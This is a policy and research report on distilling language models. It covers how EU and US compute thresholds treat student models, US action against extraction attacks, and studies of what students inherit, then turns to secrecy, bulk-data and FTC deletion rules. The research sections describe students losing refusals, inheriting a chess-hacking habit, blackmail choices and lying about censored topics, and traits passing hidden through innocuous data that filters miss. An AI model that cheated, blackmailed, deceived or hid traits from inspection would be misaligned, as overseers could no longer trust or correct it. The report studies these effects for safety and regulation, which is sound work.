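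Suppose the teacher uses 500 billion weights for each token. These are called its active weights, since many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, compared with six in training, because the model doesn't have to calculate adjustments to its weights. Generating 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the data is private, the student's developer has to add this to the total.

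Developers often generate several answers and keep the best. The guidelines require them to count the compute used to generate the discarded answers too, since they couldn't have selected the best without generating the rest. If the developer keeps one answer in ten, generation takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough by itself to pass the upper threshold.

If the synthetic data is publicly accessible, none of the compute used to generate it counts. The Commission reasons that developers may be unable to distinguish such data from other web data.

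| Where the 2 trillion tokens come from | Compute that counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A public dataset | 3.6 × 10²³ | No |
| A private dataset, with every sample kept | About 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| A private dataset, with one sample in ten kept | About 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The students in the first and third rows could be the same model, trained on the same 2 trillion carefully selected tokens. A developer could therefore take its student out of the upper tier by publishing the training data before using it. Few developers will probably do this, because it would give their competitors the data, but any developer can train on a dataset that someone else has published.

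The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which is often the largest amount. If the teacher in the example learned from 20 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the upper threshold. Counting that compute would put every student of this teacher in the upper tier, including a tiny one that only sorts emails, but excluding it means that a student nearly as capable as its teacher can avoid the presumption.

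By contrast, the Commission counts the original models' training compute towards a merged model's total. Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. If each model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Commission adds the two figures, and the merged model passes the 10²⁵ threshold even if it is no better than either original. The Commission also counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer uses as a starting point. A model's training compute therefore counts when a developer reuses its weights, but when a developer trains a new model on its answers, only the compute used to generate those answers counts. This distinction has little to do with risk, but it is convenient because the answers have a known length, while the teacher's training may be a trade secret.

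Some of the accounting would be hard to check, or even to do. Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating data don't, and a developer who threw away nine batches out of ten might describe them as either. A developer who buys answers from a competitor usually doesn't know how many weights the competitor's model uses. The guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30%, but they give no substitute figure for this case, though they give one for outsiders who modify a model.

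### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. The statutory text on the legal database Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well.

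The definition contains no rule on distillation or synthetic data. On its most natural reading, the example student has used 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. Even if California counted the computation used to generate the teacher's text, the total would reach 10²⁶ only if the developer discarded about 49 of every 50 samples. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts are part of the training process that the law counts, so, oddly, the same computation might count when a model learns from its own attempts but not when it learns from another model's.

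SB 53 also seems to leave out most people who modify other developers' models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and spends $1,000 fine-tuning it hasn't used that much computing power itself. Someone could argue that the original training run counts toward the company's total, but it would be strange to give the company the same duties as the original developer.

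New York briefly had an explicit rule on distillation. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Even this rule might not have covered the example student. The student's training would take about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, which the Commission assumes in one of its examples. At $2 per hour, the training would cost about $400,000.

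Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The new definition of covered models has no distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes it as covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

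Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the amended law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. A company that distils a model goes further by training a new one, but its own compute will usually be too low for the law to apply. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and might clarify how to count synthetic data, but it would find it harder to restore a category that the legislature removed.

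| Law | Compute threshold | Modifying another developer's model | Distilling another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Covered above a third of the original compute | Only the student's own training counts |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Status carries over if the modifier becomes a provider | Generating private data also counts, but not training the teacher |
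| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Probably covered only if the modifier used that much itself | No specific rule |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Probably the same as in California | No specific rule since March 2026 |

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Its members' proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, were still pending in early December 2026.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows another way to cover modified models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with more compute than a threshold set by a new state agency. That version also defined modification broadly enough to include giving a model new tools or removing its safeguards. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

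### Contracts and licences that follow the output

AI companies try to control distillation through their terms of use, which commonly forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. They need a contract because copyright gives little protection to purely AI-generated text.

A contract binds only the people who accept it. If a customer posts a million of a model's answers online and another company trains on them, that company hasn't broken any promise. The customer may have, but the model's owner would have to identify the customer and prove what happened.

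Companies that publish a model's weights sometimes use licences that also cover models people make from them. Google's original terms for its Gemma models treated a model as a derivative if someone had trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. Anyone distributing such a model had to pass on Google's restrictions on use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek, by contrast, released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone distil it.

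These are origin rules, and the first two apply however little of the original model the student retains. They can also affect a provider's duties under the AI Act. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare most of the required documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission accepts licences that require developers to credit the original or share derivatives under the same terms, as well as proportionate safety restrictions. But a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Llama 3.1's licence requires such permission, so Meta probably can't claim the exemption for that model.

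### The American dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), treated breaches of such terms as a national security problem in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale in this case, the targeting of restricted capabilities, and the use of unauthorised access in breach of the American companies' terms. The advisory recommends defences but imposes no penalties.

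Given those numbers, the compute rules have little to do with this dispute. If a company collected 10 billion tokens from the 500-billion-weight teacher in the earlier example, generating them would take 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's upper threshold, and training the 30-billion-weight student on them would take even less. The agencies believe that such campaigns considerably shorten the time needed to develop a frontier model. If they are right, properly counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would still miss most of the effect.

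A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would act against the companies directly by creating a public list of those responsible for extraction attacks and providing a basis for sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026). Supporters also want the government to put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not done so over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own technical safeguards.

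In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) argues that the act would slow China down and give the United States more time to develop AI safely. This depends on American companies using the extra time for safety, which nothing in the argument guarantees. Hansen opens with examples of American models that hacked outside organisations, which a law against foreign distillation wouldn't have prevented. Hansen also describes distillation as something companies do with false accounts, although many companies distil their own models or ones whose licences allow it.

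Critics cited by 商傳媒 object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of use, which differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. The critics would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. They also think the bill demands too little evidence before the government names an offender, and that the government may come to rely on what AI companies choose to disclose. They want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

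The critics' definition is better than one based on terms of use alone. It would distinguish a company running thousands of false accounts from a researcher who tests a chatbot in a way its terms forbid. It would miss a company that distils a competitor's model openly under its own name, but the competitor can cut off its access or sue. A stronger reason for federal action is that ordinary lawsuits work poorly against companies abroad.

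Both versions of the bill would protect American companies' investment and may slow their competitors, but neither would make student models safer. A student made from stolen answers may have the same dangerous abilities as one made from a freely licensed teacher, yet the bill would apply only to the company behind the first. A rule that addressed the dangers of student models would also have to cover lawful distillation.

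### Compute, capability tests and descent

A rule for distilled models could depend on the student's compute, its test performance or its descent from a powerful teacher. Compute is the only one that regulators can use before a model exists. Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training begins. A high compute threshold also spares thousands of small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless. Distillation mainly weakens the inference that a model below the threshold is safe.

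Testing a student's capabilities addresses the risk more directly, but the result depends on how hard the tester tries, and the tests take place after the developer has spent the money. Lawmakers also have to decide what level of capability matters. Under the AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this level to rise. A student that equals today's best models might therefore fall outside the definition in two years, even though it could still help someone attack a hospital's network. The moving standard makes sense if defences improve at the same pace. For dangers that don't fade, such as help with making a biological weapon, a fixed level would be better.

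A rule based on descent from another model would identify distilled models that a compute threshold misses. By itself, it would also cover almost any new language model, because nearly all of them have learned from some AI-written text on the web. A workable rule would have to apply only to deliberate distillation, or to models that learned mainly from another model's answers. It would also depend on honest records, since a developer who wants to avoid the rule can call those answers ordinary web data.

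Descent is probably most useful for deciding which models to test. If a general-purpose student learned mainly from a teacher above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law could require its developer to run standard tests for dangerous capabilities before release. A student that showed little dangerous capability would face no further duties, however powerful its teacher. New York's original clause instead imposed the law's duties on the basis of descent itself, and only the cost limit excluded harmless students.

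According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the department must consider, among other factors, how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can easily measure compute, but outsiders have more trouble verifying it because they rarely see a developer's computing records. Capability tests are easier for outsiders to verify when a developer publishes its student model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then repeat the tests.

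## What a student model keeps from its teacher

A company that trains a student on the hospital model's answers probably wants the student to learn that model's skill at diagnosis. The student may also pick up the teacher's habit of refusing certain requests, preferences that nobody meant to pass on, or information about the patients in the teacher's training data. Researchers have measured these separately, and the results differ so much that a student's score on medical questions is a poor guide to what else it picked up.

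### Abilities

How much a student learns depends heavily on its teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with fewer than a billion weights to summarise articles. A teacher that reasoned before answering scored 88.6 on a quality checklist, and its student scored 75.1. A teacher of the same size that didn't reason scored 68.8, and its student scored 56.9, about what the small model had scored before distillation.

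The gain also varies between model families. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* compared students with ordinarily trained models of the same size on how well they predicted new text. Distillation closed 78% of the gap to the teacher for OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models, but only 19% for Pythia models.

A student model seems to learn reasoning from its teacher more easily than facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found this pattern when distillation took place late in a model's initial training, even when larger teachers knew more facts than the student. Earlier in training, a moderate amount of distillation improved both. A student of the hospital's model might therefore learn to weigh symptoms well but miss rare drug interactions, and an average score could hide the difference.

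### Refusals

The best-studied students are those of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1's training included a safety stage, guided by a model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. It documented no safety training for these students, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

The students had some safety behaviour before distillation, so most studies compare them with their starting models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a distilled R1 model less safe than its starting model on every safety test. The size of the loss varies. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), six R1 students' refusal rates were only 1.3% and 4.9% lower on two measures. In *Safety Tax* (2025), a different model's score for harmful answers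 rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after training on examples of reasoning. Teaching two such models to refuse again lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 points.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. This is likely because answers to harmless questions contain plenty of reasoning and hardly any refusals. *DART* (2026) similarly suggests that students learn what a teacher does explicitly but lose the constraints it follows only implicitly.

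Developers can pass on safety behaviour deliberately. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a student on teachers' analyses of unsafe requests. Attacks from a standard test then succeeded 14% of the time with the best teacher, 51% with another, and 77% when the student was its own teacher. A student can also become safer without copying its teacher's excesses. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students learned to be safer without also refusing harmless requests. A safe teacher is therefore weak evidence of a safe student unless the developer chose the training examples to make the student safe.

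### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it to name its favourite animal. The copy chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after Cloud's team removed numbers with bad associations.

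More complex traits can also be passed on. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a model to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

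In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers it wrote down. The French rule also passed through the written numbers alone, but more weakly, even with a training set 50 times larger. A company that buys answers from a chatbot usually sees only the text, so these results probably overstate what it would pick up by accident.

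### Why the starting model matters

Cloud's team found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. They also proved a theorem, described by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, that helps to explain why. A simplified version starts with a teacher and a student that have the same weights. Further training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let the matrix *J* describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on some set of prompts. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own shift is

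*d* · *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd* = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This argument requires both models to start from the same weights.

The theorem doesn't show how far the student moves, or whether it acquires the love of owls. The owl teacher also had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines that case and finds that the instruction to love owls acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. The student learns to add a similar one. Steering failed to produce a love of raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences didn't transfer to the student either.

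A single steering vector probably doesn't fully explain what a student learns from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%. For counts above the range used in training, accuracy was 11.1% for the student and zero with the vector.

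### Paraphrases, other models and failed attempts

Paraphrasing doesn't necessarily remove a trait. Gisler and colleagues had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student trained on the result named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

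Other researchers had trouble reproducing subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found none in Llama 3.1. In a Qwen model, it often disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the usual instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile side effect of LoRA.

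Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this conclusion was too strong. When trained on about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats 3% of the time with full training and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 lists, however, full training also passed on the preference strongly. These tests used the same default instructions as the training, so they don't contradict the finding that changing the instructions can suppress the trait.

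A shared base model helped but was not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on lists of numbers and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal, among those students |
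|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Transfer between model families can still fail. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. The same model reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly, so it could learn the task.

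Ordinary text seems to pass traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In *open distillation of hereditary traits*, a 2026 post by Arthur Conmy, a Nemotron model was trained on answers from a Gemma model that nearly always chose blackmail in a test scenario. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%, but a smaller Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers hardly ever chose blackmail. Ordinary answers can reveal an attitude in ways that a filter misses, so this transfer may not be subliminal learning.

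### What the student reveals about the teacher's data

A student model can reveal which records were in its teacher's training data even if the student wasn't trained on them. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) took students distilled using other data and used shadow models, as in the attacks on synthetic data, to guess whether each student's teacher had trained on a given record. The guesses were less accurate on average than when they attacked the teachers directly, but nearly as accurate for many records. For 5% of the records in a Texas hospital dataset, distillation reduced the attack's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

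The information travels through the teacher's answers about other examples. In one case, researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot was in the training data by looking only at the model's predictions for ten other images. Most of the ten weren't birds but had similar red colours, and training on the parrot photograph had made the model slightly more likely to call them birds. Similarly, training on the record of a patient with an unusual illness could change the hospital model's answers about similar patients, and the student would learn from those answers.

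Exact text seems to pass on less often. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, the main student, trained on the teacher's probabilities, reproduced 0.07% of its training examples, compared with 0.17% for an ordinarily trained model of the same size and 0.33% for the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's written text had the same overall rate, but memorised 50 examples that apparently came through the teacher, compared with 18 for the main student. Both students' training also included the original texts or their openings, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what a student would retain if it had no access to the hospital's file.

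Translation models gave the opposite result. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that students produced 3.4% more exact copies of the original translations than same-sized models trained directly on those translations. The students also had 57% more cases in which part of a sentence was enough to trigger a memorised translation. The hospital therefore can't assume that distillation protects its patients. If it trained the teacher with differential privacy, a student that never used the patients' records would keep the same guarantee.

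### Showing that one model learned from another

A rule based on descent needs a way to check a developer's claim that it did not distill a model. Asking the student its name is not a reliable test. When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models from the training examples Gemma generated, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma, but it showed Gemma's tendency to express distress as strongly as before.

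More careful tests measure how closely a suspect model's behaviour matches the teacher's. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some practice models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. Their test flagged every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about 2% of independent models. If 20 of 1,000 models were distilled from the teacher, it would flag those 20 and about 20 independent ones. The study is preliminary and used only one teacher.

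Error rates can be much lower when a developer has reused another model's weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that an existing test detected 146 of 160 cases of this reuse and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. These results are little evidence of how well a test would detect distillation, where the student may have entirely different weights.

Independent models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar data. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of two medical diagnosis models whose outputs are alike because they share a subject. With about 200 prompts, even a negligible resemblance can be statistically significant, according to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). Its method therefore identifies a teacher only if two different sets of prompts lead to the same one and the resemblance exceeds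 a threshold set using known models.

Watermarks provide stronger evidence. A student trained on watermarked text may learn to favour the same "green" tokens as its teacher. The teacher's owner can check for this with the watermark key, ignoring tokens that the student could copy from the prompt. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), testers who knew which watermarked texts the student might have used detected the mark with a *p*-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 1% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked. Fewer than one in 100,000 models without such training should produce a result that strong by chance. All three watermarks in *TextSeal* (2026) survived distillation, and students in *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) acquired a mark from a teacher that only scored their answers. That mark was still detectable after further ordinary training, though deliberate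 attempts to remove it weakened it.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that the test assumes the student's output is independent of the secret key and looks for evidence against this. A tiny *p*-value doesn't show that anyone distilled the teacher on purpose, because a student trained on the teacher's text from public websites would also produce one. Such unintended distillation will become more common as companies mark their output to comply with EU law and people post it online. A company could use a separate key for each customer to show whose answers the student had learned from, but it would still need other evidence that the customer hadn't published them first.

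### What the training data can show

Reading a student's training examples can reveal a patient's diagnosis, dangerous instructions or a lack of refusals. It can also expose some traits that look hidden. Feng and colleagues describe text that seemed unrelated to a teacher's preference, though human readers and AI judges could often find subtle traces of that preference in it.

Finding nothing suspicious in the training data is weak evidence that a student hasn't picked up a trait from its teacher. Conmy trained a Llama model on 20,000 answers from a Qwen model that often lied about topics censored in China. A filter found only four examples on those topics. After Conmy removed them, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with 1% for the original Llama. Adding 660 honest answers about China reduced that rate to about 5%, but this worked because Conmy already knew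 which trait to look for.

The same data can also affect different students very differently, as in the cat experiment, where the rates were 3% and 87%. An inspector who sees only the data can't know which starting model and training method a developer will choose. Egan and colleagues therefore examine the student's weights. They fine-tune copies of one model on several sets of a teacher's answers and look for a change that all the copies share. They can then amplify that change to see what it does. This recovered animal preferences without anyone naming the animal in advance. However, the method always returns some change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and it can miss a trait that appears in only some of the datasets.

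Testing the student's behaviour is more direct, but the tester has to find a situation that reveals the trait. A tester who never used a woman's name would not have found the French rule in any of Dubiński and colleagues' students. Gisler and colleagues suggest also recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Traits are often easier to detect in the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues' teachers answered in French for more than 95% of prompts with a woman's name, about four times as often as their students did.

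## Rules that no transformation removes

A developer can test a distilled model extensively and still be unable to prove that nothing carried over from its source. Some American rules avoid this problem by continuing to apply no matter how the source is transformed. Most of these rules have limits, some of them unexpected.

### Paraphrased secrets

Under Executive Order 13526, which governs most US state secrets, an authorised official classifies information whose disclosure would damage national security. Anyone who reuses that information in a new document has to carry the marking over, which is called derivative classification. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, defines it as the "incorporation, paraphrasing, restating or generation in new form" of classified information, in a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Derivative classification*. This definition covers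 an AI summary but not plain copying, because a copy keeps the markings it already has.

A submarine's position is just as useful to an enemy when reworded, so up to this point the order works as a content rule. Unusually, though, the writer can't decide alone that the information is no longer secret. A 1982 regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission, also on CustomsMobile, gives a summary the same classification as its source. If the information seems to have changed enough to justify a lower level, the writer must first consult the agency that classified it. An analyst who reduces a secret report to "the navy operates submarines" has probably removed everything sensitive, but can't release the sentence on their own authority. This restriction makes sense because the analyst may not know that one harmless-looking date would expose an informant. But it also means that harmless summaries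 stay secret when nobody asks the agency.

Combining documents can also create a secret. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the order's standards. A fuel delivery, a repair schedule and a list of cancelled holidays might each be harmless, but together they could show when a fleet will sail.

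Time ends classified status more reliably than editing does. The official who classifies information sets a date or event for its release, normally no more than 25 years away. The order then automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value once they are 25 years old, with exceptions such as the identities of informants. Agencies must also check their classification guides against current policy (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, 2010), and anyone can ask for a review of a particular document. A leak does not automatically declassify anything. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so if a journalist works out the submarine's position from public photographs, the journalist's finding is not classified.

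### Health data that hostile states may not buy

The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by six "countries of concern" and by people and companies tied to them. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Once a dataset exceeds a set volume, the rule applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted", according to the text on ReadRegs' *Title 28*.

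| Type of data | Covered above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a device ID and an email address | 100,000 people |

The Sensitive Data Rule covers some data about the government in any amount. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* gives as examples precise locations tied to government facilities and personal data about current or former officials.

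The Justice Department's reasoning starts with who might buy the data. A foreign intelligence service may already hold stolen files to match against a de-identified table, can spend years re-identifying people, and can store encrypted data until it can break the encryption. Privacy tests also don't cover some of the information such a buyer wants. In November 2017, the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' combined exercise routes. Two months later, analysts noticed that the jogging tracks showed the outlines of military bases, which were visible without identifying any jogger.

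Suppose an American hospital has a file on 12,000 patients and de-identifies it under HIPAA's Safe Harbor. HIPAA then lets the hospital sell the file to anyone, but the bulk data rule forbids selling it to a Chinese company. The hospital can sell it to a French company, but only under a contract that bans resale to the six countries. A file on 5,000 patients would be below the limit for health data. If it also included the genomes of 150 of them, the rule would cover it, because a combined file is subject to the lowest limit among its types of data. The hospital can't avoid the limit by selling 6,000 records in March and another 6,000 to the same buyer in June, because sales within 12 months are counted together.

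The rule has many exemptions, including ordinary financial services, official US government business and federally funded research, many transfers within a corporate group, and clinical trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Companies can also send health data to a foreign regulator to get a drug approved, if they de-identify or pseudonymise it first. The hospital may generally hire a Chinese-owned software supplier under federal security requirements, which can include masking and encryption. The main exception is bulk genomic data, which the rule bars the supplier from accessing at all.

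The rule is less strict about trained models. In one of its examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on, so licensing it to a Chinese parent company counts as selling that data. The rule would presumably not restrict a model from which nobody could retrieve the records, so for models it is a content rule. The status of synthetic data is less clear, since invented patients are arguably not "U.S. persons".

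The definition of sensitive data also excludes anything already lawfully available in an open-access repository. The Chinese company that can't buy the hospital's file could therefore download it if someone had lawfully posted it there. The exclusion is practical, because nobody can recall a public file, but it leaves a gap where HIPAA allows publication.

### Deleting models built on wrongly obtained data

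Until 2019, a company caught training software on data it had no right to use could usually delete the data and keep the software. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the change to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data.

The best-known order came in 2021 against Everalbum, whose photo storage app, Ever, had supplied faces for training facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete any models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. This applied however small the share of that information was, and even if a model retained nothing about anyone. The requirement was also broader than the alleged wrong, since Everalbum could keep face embeddings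 (numerical descriptions of faces) from users who gave express consent, but the clause on models had no exception for consent.

Later orders extended the approach. In 2022, the FTC announced that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data they had collected from children without parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. According to the FTC, its settlement required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

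The FTC relies mostly on the company's own statements to verify compliance. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. These measures can't prove that no copy survives on a forgotten drive. Deletion also makes a hidden copy harder to detect, because the tests that identify a reused or distilled model compare it with the original. The FTC could solve this by keeping a sealed copy of the model, or at least a record of its answers to a fixed set of prompts. The Everalbum order lets the company keep material that a government agency requests.

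Since then, the FTC has moved away from ordering companies to delete models. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (FTC, 2026) bans OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but orders no deletion, and Clarifai wasn't a party. *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Clarifai nonetheless certified in April that it had deleted 3 million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the day of the settlement, FTC Commissioner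 Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures".

For location data, the FTC now accepts transformation as a remedy. Its order against the data broker Gravy Analytics required the company to delete old location data unless it had consent or the data was "deidentified or rendered non-sensitive", according to the National Law Review. An order against the carmaker General Motors, dated 14 January 2026 in Parker Poe's *FTC Finalizes Order Alleging Improper Collection and Sale of Geolocation Data* (2026), gives the company 180 days to delete old driving data. The FTC's *Decision and Order* in that case covers data that algorithms derive from a car's records, but not data that GM de-identifies after collecting it. GM may also keep what it needs for research and product development. In May, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026)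 gave the data broker Kochava 90 days to de-identify its old location data or make it non-sensitive.

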